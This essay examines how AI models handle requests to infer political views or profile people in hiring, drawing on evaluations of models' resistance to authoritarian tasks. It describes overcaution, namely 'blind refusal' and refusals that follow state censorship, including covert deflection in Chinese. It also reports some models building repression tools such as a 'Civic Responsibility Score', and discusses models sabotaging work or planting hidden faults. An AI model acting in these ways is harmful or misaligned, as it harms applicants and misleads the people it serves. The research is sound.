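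Nearly every hiring tool excludes people on a large scale, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected. The pledge must therefore use "scaled exclusion" to mean some unfair kind of exclusion. The term would fairly describe shared rejection, but it doesn't indicate which kind is meant.

Anthropic trains Claude on a long document it calls a constitution, which it published in January 2026. The constitution lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values for Claude to weigh against each other. In it, Anthropic also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on pre-release tests, rates the model's adherence to the constitution as equal to or better than that of any earlier model on all 15 dimensions measured. Anthropic wrote the constitution,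 trained the model and designed the test, so outside tests are a useful check.

Other developers require less. Google's policy of December 2024 lets customers automate decisions in areas such as employment if a person supervises them. Meta's terms for its Llama 4 models forbid users to infer private or sensitive information about people unless they have the legal right to do so, which is easy to satisfy where the law allows nearly any inference from public posts. Anyone can also download Llama and run it on their own computers, where Meta can't see the requests. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3.2 model under a standard software license that places no limits on use.

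### The Dictatorship Eval

In March 2026 Hall tested how five models respond when someone asks for help gaining undue power over other people. He wrote 138 scenarios based on what authoritarian rulers have done, such as building mass surveillance systems, spreading disinformation and using a company's data to find its critics. The scenarios had six levels of difficulty, from blunt requests to routine programming work on software with a repressive purpose.

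Language models scored the responses from 1 to 5, and no model graded itself. Hall calculated the share of scenarios in which a model's response scored 4 or 5, which meant the model had refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, xAI's Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 percent. When the request developed over several messages, Claude and GPT still resisted every time, Grok resisted much less often, and DeepSeek complied with everything.

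In one answer, DeepSeek designed something close to loyalty screening, a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorized protests. In minutes, an official using DeepSeek could have a scheme comparable to the points system that Rongcheng's officials worked out by hand.

The models differed far less on programming tasks, where all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. Claude added logging to software that gave worse answers to users it had classed as critics of the company. Hall had written the surrounding code to make the purpose obvious. Claude occasionally objected, and once declined to improve a program for identifying political dissidents and targeting them for disruption.

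A similar case had already occurred outside of tests. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, apparently run from China, after ChatGPT had helped their users debug software meant to monitor social media for human rights protests.

The programming result matters for hiring because employers rarely ask a chatbot for a blacklist. Their vendors build products, mostly through small technical tasks such as speeding up a query or merging two tables. A model that considers each task in isolation will help build a blacklist as readily as it would a payroll system.

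### Later results

Hall has since expanded the test. By July 2026 it covered 20 models and 103 scenarios in nine levels. He kept the scenarios private so that developers couldn't train on them. The figures below are from Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, which copied them from the test's public leaderboard.

| Model | Developer | Share of scenarios resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 91.3% |
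| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 91.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 75.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1.0% |

The copy has at least one mistake, because it gives Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, zero overall but a perfect score on direct requests. The order of the top few models also means little, because with 103 scenarios, a score near 90 percent has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

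Still, country of origin doesn't seem to explain why some models in the table complied more than others. Kimi K3 is Chinese and did about as well as the best American models, while DeepSeek's models, also Chinese, did worst. More capable models don't always resist more either. Gemini 3.1 Pro is very capable but resisted only about half the time.

Newer models seem to have improved on programming tasks, but some of the difference may come from the test itself. At one level, where the harmful purpose emerges over a series of coding requests, Claude Fable 5 resisted in 22 of 24 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 also resisted in 71 percent of cases at this level. The same model had complied with almost every coding task in March, so the test must have changed. A series of requests gives a model more chances to notice what it is building than a single bug fix does, and a vendor's engineers may well ask only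 for a bug fix.

In another level, the harmful content is in a data file, such as a spreadsheet. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted in 12 of 24 cases and Fable 5 in all 21. With so few cases, the true resistance rate for Opus 4.8 could be from about 30 to 70 percent. This level is probably the closest to recruitment, where a model typically receives applicants' data as rows in a table.

### How far to trust the scores

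Nobody has yet published a human check of the judges. Hall wrote in a reply to a reader on his newsletter, Free Systems, that the judging had looked good when he inspected it by hand and that he was working on a proper validation. He thinks the task is simple because the judge only has to decide whether the model went along with the request. He also wrote that on harder tests he had seen "HUGE gaps" between a default model judge and human experts.

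Some responses are hard to classify even on this simple question. A version of GPT-5.4 wrote guidelines for giving less weight to sources critical of OpenAI, but warned that the guidelines might lead to viewpoint discrimination. The model still provided the guidelines, so a judge who gave it credit for the warning would make it look safer than it was.

Training may affect the scores too. In May 2026 Hall reported in Free Systems that Anthropic was using his test to train its models as well as to evaluate them. Anthropic is more cautious, describing a measure called "Undermining liberal democracy" in the Opus 4.8 system card as "inspired by" Hall's test. Training against these requests is desirable, but a model that has practiced on similar scenarios may do better on the test than in unfamiliar situations. Keeping the newer scenarios private reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since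 they probably resemble the published ones.

The scores also measure only resistance, so a model that refused every request would get 100 percent. They can't show whether Fable 5 would help a city clerk with an ordinary voter list.

In a narrower test, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) found that ChatGPT gave substantive surveillance help for 33 of 55 plainly worded requests. The requests were meant to show the range of its answers, not how often it complies, so the figure applies only to them.

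### When refusal serves the powerful

A model that refuses often may be following the wrong rules. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether ten models' refusals follow the political boundaries that a government enforces. In one experiment they changed only the setting of a political request, placing it in China, a foreign democracy or a made-up place. Models developed in China were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. General caution can't explain this, because a merely cautious model would treat all three settings alike.

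A second experiment varied whether a request would help people organize and whether it supported or opposed the government. The first factor affected the responses more. The Chinese models refused more often to help mobilize people, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese censorship similarly found that censors often leave harsh criticism online but remove posts that could help people organize.

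The models were less selective than the censors, however. They also refused some criticism that involved no organizing, although they could tell the two apart when asked. In Chinese, they tended to deflect the question instead of openly refusing, so a user might not realize that the model had withheld anything.

Liu and colleagues caution that their experiments can't separate the effects of regulations, training data and design choices, which all vary with a model's country of origin. The difference between settings also appeared in models that anyone can download, which suggests that the restriction can persist when the model is used in other countries. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, raises the same worry in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) about products whose makers may not know that the underlying model refuses political criticism.

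These findings concern what models refuse to write. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a model that refuses to help organize a rally also gives a lower score to an applicant who has organized one. An employer who chooses such a model for its price would have reason to test for this.

American models can have a related fault that researchers call "blind refusal", which means refusing to help someone break a rule without regard to whether the rule is defensible. The researchers tested 18 configurations of models from seven families on requests for help with breaking a rule. The invented cases combined five kinds of reason why someone may be justified in breaking a rule with 19 kinds of authority that might have made it. The researchers recorded whether each model helped and, separately, whether it recognized the reasons against the rule. The separation is useful because a model can recognize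 that a rule is unjust and still refuse to help.

Blind refusal could make quiet exclusion worse. If an applicant asks a model how to keep an employer's screening software from finding her posts about a union, the model might decline because she is trying to get around a company's procedure. The same model might summarize her posts for the employer, whose request looks like normal business. No published test has compared how models respond to these two requests.

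### Ordinary hiring requests

Existing tests mostly concern governments, or companies trying to silence their critics. Anthropic's measure covers actions that "seriously and directly threaten the functioning of liberal democracy", such as planning a coup or using government surveillance for political ends. It does not cover a recruiter who rejects every warehouse applicant who has ever complained about safety.

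A hiring manager might give a model 300 applications with links to public profiles and ask it to flag anyone who could cause friction in the team. The request would probably look harmless because it doesn't mention politics or unions, and the model could answer without mentioning them either. If it lowered the score of a former shop steward, it would most likely call him "confrontational". A test that counts refusals would record this as a normal, helpful answer.

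Experiments suggest that models often do such work when asked. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o guess people's political parties, and Mao and colleagues had seven models choose between résumés. Both groups were studying the models' answers and weren't testing for refusals. Some of the models are now old, and their successors may refuse more often.

Hall's March tests also differed from real products in having no system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before any user types anything. A vendor's product nearly always has one, which might describe the model as an experienced recruiter whose job is to protect the company from bad hires. In Karvonen and Marks' tests, adding realistic details about a company brought back racial and gender gaps. Such instructions may weaken a model's caution about political inferences in the same way, but nobody has published a test of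 this.

Such a test would not be hard to run. A researcher could give models realistic batches of applications in which some pairs differ only in a sign of political or union activity. Some instructions could openly ask the model to identify activists, others could ask about "culture fit", and others could ask only for a ranking by experience. For each, the researcher would record whether the model inferred anyone's views, whether the inference changed the ranking and whether the output disclosed this to the recruiter. The test should also include legitimate checks, such as a school asking whether a prospective teacher has publicly threatened children, so that a model can't score well by refusing every request. People would need to judge at least a sample of the answers, because a model judge could easily miss a phrase like "may not suit our environment".

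Developers could learn more from their own records. They can see how customers phrase such requests and how often the model answers, although reading customers' hiring files raises privacy problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor use to enforce their policies. Counting requests to judge someone's character, and publishing the total without names, would show whether the bans on scoring people have any effect.

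## What a model should do when asked to infer views or build profiles

Anyone who tests how models handle hiring requests has to decide which answers count as right, and people disagree about that. Some think a model should never infer the politics of a named private person. Others think a model is a tool, so the law and the customer should decide what it does. Still others think the model should judge each request by its context.

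### A rule against inferring politics

In 2014 the Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched a web app called Radar. People who signed up got an alert when someone they followed on Twitter seemed to be in distress. The charity didn't tell the people it monitored or ask for their consent. It said that all the tweets were public, "so user privacy is not an issue". Many Twitter users disagreed, and the charity took Radar offline permanently nine days after the launch.

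In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) use this case to argue against the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Thomson held that a person who leaves a picture where others can hardly avoid seeing it has waived her right to keep it private, even if she didn't mean to. The same reasoning seems to cover whatever people can work out from the picture. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody waives a right by accident, so a person keeps her right over facts she didn't know others could infer from her posts and wouldn't have wanted public. They draw on Andrei Marmor's idea that privacy protects a reasonable measure of control over how we present ourselves to different people.

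The warehouse applicant, for example, may complain about electric cars without suspecting that someone could guess her political party from it. She may also want her friends to know things that she doesn't want her employer to know.

A flat rule also has practical advantages because a recruiter can't talk the model out of it with a good story, and an applicant knows in advance what the model will do. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) says that rules are predictable and hard to manipulate, but warns that they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. It also requires Claude only to weigh privacy against other values, which may outweigh it. Shany's *In Claude We Trust?* (2026) asks what is missing when such a document doesn't name human rights.

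The rule protects some people whom Rumbold and Wilson's argument doesn't cover, such as a man who campaigns for a party under his own name and so has published his politics on purpose. The rule is also too narrow to stop much quiet exclusion, because an employer can still ask which applicants are "confrontational" instead of which are socialists.

### Leaving it to the law and the customer

A man who guesses his neighbor's politics from her bumper sticker hasn't violated her rights. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* defends an "Inference Principle", which says that someone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. On this view, a recruiter who is allowed to read a post is also allowed to draw conclusions from it, even with the help of software.

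There is also a political argument against models refusing requests based on their own view of what is good for society. OpenAI says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey this way, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Hall, setting out both sides, writes that a request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could be ordinary public administration or part of a system of repression, depending on facts the model can't see. Democracies already have laws and elected governments to control what people do with their tools. And because a few companies make the leading models, one company's mistaken refusal affects thousands of customers at once, much as a mistake in a shared score affects many applicants.

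OpenAI doesn't fully adopt this position. It also tells its models not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if that information is online.

The Inference Principle covers only privacy. An employer can respect an applicant's privacy and still treat her unfairly by rejecting her for her politics, which is legal for private employers in many parts of the United States. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. Defenders of the tool view can fairly answer that contractors don't write their own safety codes.

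### Contextual integrity

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy means that information flows in ways appropriate to the social setting. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of someone who tells an AI system about an illness while asking for health advice. If the system later uses this when drafting an email to a colleague, it moves the information into a setting with different norms, even though the user disclosed it willingly.

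Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) explain in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that a complete description of any information flow must specify five things. The table applies them to a post about a strike.

| | The original post | A vendor's report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman, as a friend | The same woman, as a job applicant |
| Sender | The woman | The vendor |
| Recipient | Friends and passersby online | A recruiter |
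| Type of information | An opinion about a strike | The label "hostile to management" |
| Condition of transfer | She shares it freely | The vendor sells it without telling her |

Calling the post "publicly available" leaves most of this out. Engelmann and Nissenbaum complain that data brokers have justified their dossiers with such incomplete descriptions for decades. American health privacy law is more specific about who may receive which information and what they may do with it.

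Established norms can be bad, so the theory needs a further test. A norm is legitimate if it supports the purposes and values of its setting. Hiring is presumably meant to find someone who will do the job well and to give candidates a fair chance at it. Telling a warehouse manager how an applicant votes serves neither purpose.

Applying the theory to AI is harder. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that one instruction to an AI agent can set off actions across several services, each with its own norms or none yet. It also reports disagreement over whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory. Models may also be poor judges of context. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another sought it. The models shared the information with the rightful recipients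 when needed, but also with people who had no right to it.

### Judging one person by a group's statistics

When a model infers someone's political party, it applies a pattern found in a group (people who write like this usually vote Republican) to that person. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) observes that most people think this is sometimes wrong, but that it has been surprisingly hard to explain why if the pattern is real. One popular answer is that it fails to treat the person as an individual, but by that standard almost every algorithmic decision would be wrong.

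*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) surveys the debate and cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argues that every assessment involves some generalization. A recruiter who values ten years' experience, for example, relies on the fact that experienced people usually do better. The paper also mentions the view that generalizations with some basis in fact are rational and therefore acceptable, but the example it gives, not hiring women because they may become pregnant, discredits that view more than it supports it.

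The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. Benjamin Eidelson thinks it means giving proper weight to how the person has shaped her own life and respecting her ability to choose for herself. On both accounts, an employer treats the warehouse applicant badly if he ignores her ten years of work and rejects her over a guess about which party she supports.

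A puzzle from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raises a different worry. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. If the organizers sue a spectator at random, the chance that he sneaked in is 50.1 percent, which is enough to meet the "more likely than not" standard. Yet hardly anyone thinks the organizers should win. One explanation is that the evidence against him would be the same if he had paid. Raising the figure to 90 percent wouldn't change that, and he would still have no specific evidence to rebut.

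Hertweck, Heitz and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that decisions based on group probabilities violate a right to be treated as an individual. They suggest that fairness between groups can at least ensure that the resulting harms and benefits fall proportionately. This is a reasonable second best for a lender, who has to estimate risk, but an employer doesn't need to guess at anyone's politics.

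### Five checks

Taken together, the two bodies of theory suggest five things for a model to check:

1. whether the request concerns an identifiable person, and whether that person is private or holds public office
2. whether the person agreed, and could have refused without losing much
3. whether the output will feed a decision about that person
4. whether the trait is relevant to the decision
5. whether the person can see the output and answer it

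Some checks matter more than others, so a model shouldn't just count how many a request passes. If the output will inform a decision and the trait is irrelevant to that decision, an applicant's signed consent form doesn't make the request acceptable. If the output won't affect anyone in particular, the other checks matter much less.

### A recruiter wants applicants sorted by politics

Suppose a recruiter uploads 300 applications for warehouse jobs, along with the applicants' posts, and asks the model to sort the applicants by the political party they probably support. The request fails all five checks, so the model should decline. It can offer to compare the applicants on experience, certificates and availability for shifts, or to write interview questions about the work.

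The recruiter supplied the posts himself, but he doesn't have the party labels until the model produces them. His request is therefore different from summarizing or classifying sensitive text that a user provides, which OpenAI allows because someone who already has the text gains little that is dangerous.

He might also say that he is hiring for a political campaign and that the applicants have agreed. Politics would then be relevant, but the model can't verify any of this. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. This can be put as a formula. Let *p* be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, *H* the average harm each of them would do, and *B* the average benefit to each of the others. Answering does more good than harm if

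(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*, which means *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Here *B* is small, because a real campaign can ask applicants about their politics on the application form, and the model can offer to draft the question. *H* is large, because up to 300 people could lose a fair chance at a job. If *H* is 99 times *B*, the model should decline when more than one in a hundred senders would misuse the list. Nobody has measured these quantities, but a model can estimate them roughly without knowing whether this recruiter is telling the truth.

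### A manager wants an "attitude risk" score

A manager who uploads his team's chat messages and asks for an "attitude risk" score for each person has a better case, because dealing with conduct at work is part of his job. The model can list specific incidents, such as threats, insults or missed handovers, with dates and enough of the conversation to show what happened. It should decline to use them to score each person's character. It could offer to draft written standards of conduct, or an anonymous survey to find out why people are unhappy.

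The score is flawed because it relies on what Engelmann and Nissenbaum call "proxy hopping." Software infers one thing from the data, then uses that inference as evidence for another. To score attitude, it might infer anger from messages, a bad attitude from anger, and future trouble from the bad attitude. If each step is right 80 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 51 percent of the time.

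Even if the manager promises to review every score himself, the model shouldn't produce them, because people in experiments mostly followed biased AI advice. Human review works better when the reviewer has evidence he can check, such as a dated message whose author he can ask about it, than when he has only a score like 7 out of 10.

He could also download an open model such as Llama and get his score from that. This weakens the case for refusing less than it seems to. Let *a* be the share of misusers whom a refusal actually stops, and *b* the share of legitimate users whom it leaves without help. Refusing is then better if

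*paH* > (1 − *p*)*bB*

If both groups find a substitute equally easily, *a* equals *b* and they cancel out, so the comparison stays the same. Open models strengthen the case for complying only if misusers are more likely than other people to switch. That is plausible for a secret police force, but a busy manager using the chatbot his company pays for may well settle for the list of incidents.

### A clearance officer wants a file summarized

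A model should summarize an applicant's file against the thirteen published clearance guidelines when an officer asks it to. The applicant agreed to the investigation, the guidelines are relevant to the decision, and the agency must give her written reasons if it denies her clearance. The model should give a page reference for each fact, list the facts in her favor beside each concern, and point out records that may belong to someone else. It should decline to rate her overall loyalty or guess at sympathies the file doesn't document. It can instead draft questions for the officer to ask her.

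The objection that developers gain power over lawful institutions is strongest here. An elected government is responsible for these rules, and a company that blocked their ordinary use would be substituting its own judgment for the government's. Anthropic tells Claude to consider whether those using power follow a fair process, are accountable and act openly. A clearance review does fairly well on all three, certainly better than revoking student visas on undefined grounds.

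Governments can also push back. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in response to their dispute, according to the University of Oxford. If one developer refuses a request, an agency can still use another supplier or its own analysts, but a refusal would come much closer to a veto if every leading developer adopted the same rule. Developers should therefore publish their limits so that legislators and voters can dispute those limits.

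Review can become a formality in this case too if the officer reads only the summary. Page references help only if he follows them to the file. The agency could check for this by having a second officer decide a sample of cases from the full file, without seeing the summary, and comparing the two officers' decisions.

### An engineer wants a bug fixed in a citizen-trust database

An engineer asks a model to fix how a program handles dates. Partway through, the model finds that the program lowers residents' scores for attending protests and that a low score stops them from buying train tickets. Hall found that models almost always complete such tasks.

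Anthropic says a model with concerns should decline a task before starting it, as a surgeon should decline an operation rather than stop halfway. A model should therefore read enough of the surrounding code to see what it does before changing anything. If the purpose becomes clear only midway, the model should stop at a point where the data are intact, undo any half-finished change, and tell the engineer what it found and what it has and hasn't done. It shouldn't plant a hidden fault. It should also be very reluctant to contact anyone outside, because it may be the target of a trick or may be missing facts, such as that the program is a simulation for a course on surveillance.

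The model should decline to improve the part that punishes protesters. It can offer to remove that rule, or to build a page where residents can see and correct their records. But the bug itself may be hurting people, for example by counting old penalties twice. In that case, the model could help the engineer identify the affected residents so that the city can cancel the incorrect penalties.

Anthropic's reason for refusing such work is that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed "many hands", such as soldiers who follow orders and officials who carry out policies. If software does the work, fewer people can refuse. A defender of the tool view can reply that a model can't distinguish a tyrant's database from a register of benefit fraud. Hall proposes giving models the ability to recognize what they are building, and letting laws and contracts determine when they should act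 on it. That is sensible where such laws exist, but they are rarest in the cities most likely to punish protesters.

### Research, journalism and one's own posts

Refusals can also block useful work. A scholar who wants to classify 200,000 anonymous posts by political leaning, to study how arguments spread, isn't making a decision about anyone. The model should classify the posts, allow "unclear" as an answer, and suggest checking a sample by hand. It should decline to match posts to real names. It can also suggest publishing totals instead of full posts, since anyone can paste a distinctive sentence into a search engine and find its author. Anthropic exempts aggregated or anonymized analysis from its surveillance rules, unless the user has a purpose that those rules prohibit.

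A recruiter could exploit this exemption by replacing 300 names with row numbers and matching the rows to the names afterward. Columns for salary expectations or notice periods would reveal that the rows are job applicants, but a careful recruiter would delete those too. A model should not refuse every bulk request to prevent this, even though it will sometimes be deceived, because refusing would block far more research than discrimination.

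If a user asks what her own posts reveal, the model should answer frankly, including about her politics, and say which posts led to each guess and how uncertain it is. This is one of the few ways an applicant can find out what an employer's software might infer about her. The model can also offer to explain her privacy settings. Most people who ask this are probably curious about themselves, though somebody could paste in another person's posts and claim them as his own. If the same user submits forty different sets of posts as his own, the model should become suspicious and decline.

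When a journalist asks about a senator's record, the model should provide the senator's votes, speeches and donors, with sources, because voters are entitled to judge her politics and she can answer in public. The model should decline to guess the senator's religion from her shopping or to profile her teenage daughter, but it can suggest questions for the journalist to send to the senator's office. OpenAI similarly lets its models give out a mayor's office phone number but not her personal one.

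Reporters also investigate private people, such as a secret donor or a police officer who may belong to a violent group. A rule against inferring any private person's politics would hinder that work. The model can help by collecting what the officer wrote and did, which the reporter can verify and ask him about, without guessing what he believes.

### How to decline

A model that won't do something should say so. Anthropic wants Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector", which may keep its reasons to itself but must not pass off deliberately poor work as its best. If a model secretly spoiled the recruiter's list to protect the applicants, the recruiter would still use it, so the model would be rejecting people at random while he believed he had a reason.

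The message can be short and needn't accuse anyone. The model could say, "I haven't sorted these applicants by politics, but I can compare them on the requirements in the job advertisement." OpenAI similarly tells its models to suggest another route when the user's goal is legitimate. It also tells them never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. That seems right, because a dishonest user will lie. The model can still ask which skills the job requires, because the answer improves the work whatever the recruiter intended.

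Declining is riskier when no person reads the reply. If a vendor's program is built to read a number from 0 to 5 and gets a sentence, it may record a zero, which would exclude the person the refusal was meant to protect. Vendors should give the model a separate code for "not assessed" and send those applications to a person. If there is no such code, the model should leave the score blank rather than make up a middling one.

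### Where the positions part

The table compares what each position implies.

| Request | Never infer politics | Law and customer decide | Judge by context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort applicants by party | Decline | Do it where lawful | Decline |
| Score "attitude risk" | Not covered, unless the score reveals politics | Do it where lawful | List incidents, decline the score |
| Summarize a clearance file | Do it, without inferring politics | Do it | Do it, without a loyalty rating |
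| Fix the citizen-trust database | Not covered, if it only records protests | Do it where lawful | Stop and raise the concern |
| Classify anonymous posts | Do it | Do it | Do it, without names |
| Explain the user's own posts | Do it, if the rule protects people only from others | Do it | Do it |
| Report a senator's record | Do it | Do it | Do it |

The positions agree about most research, journalism and self-examination. In the European Union they also mostly agree about the recruiter, because data protection law already restricts what he wants. They disagree seriously about lawful requests that harm people and requests with no mention of politics. A flat rule helps little with the second kind, which is probably more common in hiring. The best approach seems to be a firm default against labeling named private people's politics for use in decisions about them, with judgment by context for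 everything else.

If tests showed that a false story usually persuades models to sort applicants by party, the default should become an absolute rule. Ebead and colleagues' result suggests that it does, though they studied disclosure, not inference. Evidence that an absolute rule blocks many reporters and few recruiters would favor letting the model use judgment. The case for the tool view would be much stronger if applicants everywhere could see their scores and contest them before a person who often changed the result, because a model would then have less to protect them from. The case would be weaker if developers' records showed that customers often ask for political sorting and that their reviewers approve almost all of it.

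Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Rumbold and Wilson think that working out a secret from a person's public posts can wrong her, while the Inference Principle implies that it leaves her right to privacy intact. Better tests of models also won't settle the disagreement over whether a company may refuse a lawful order from an elected government.
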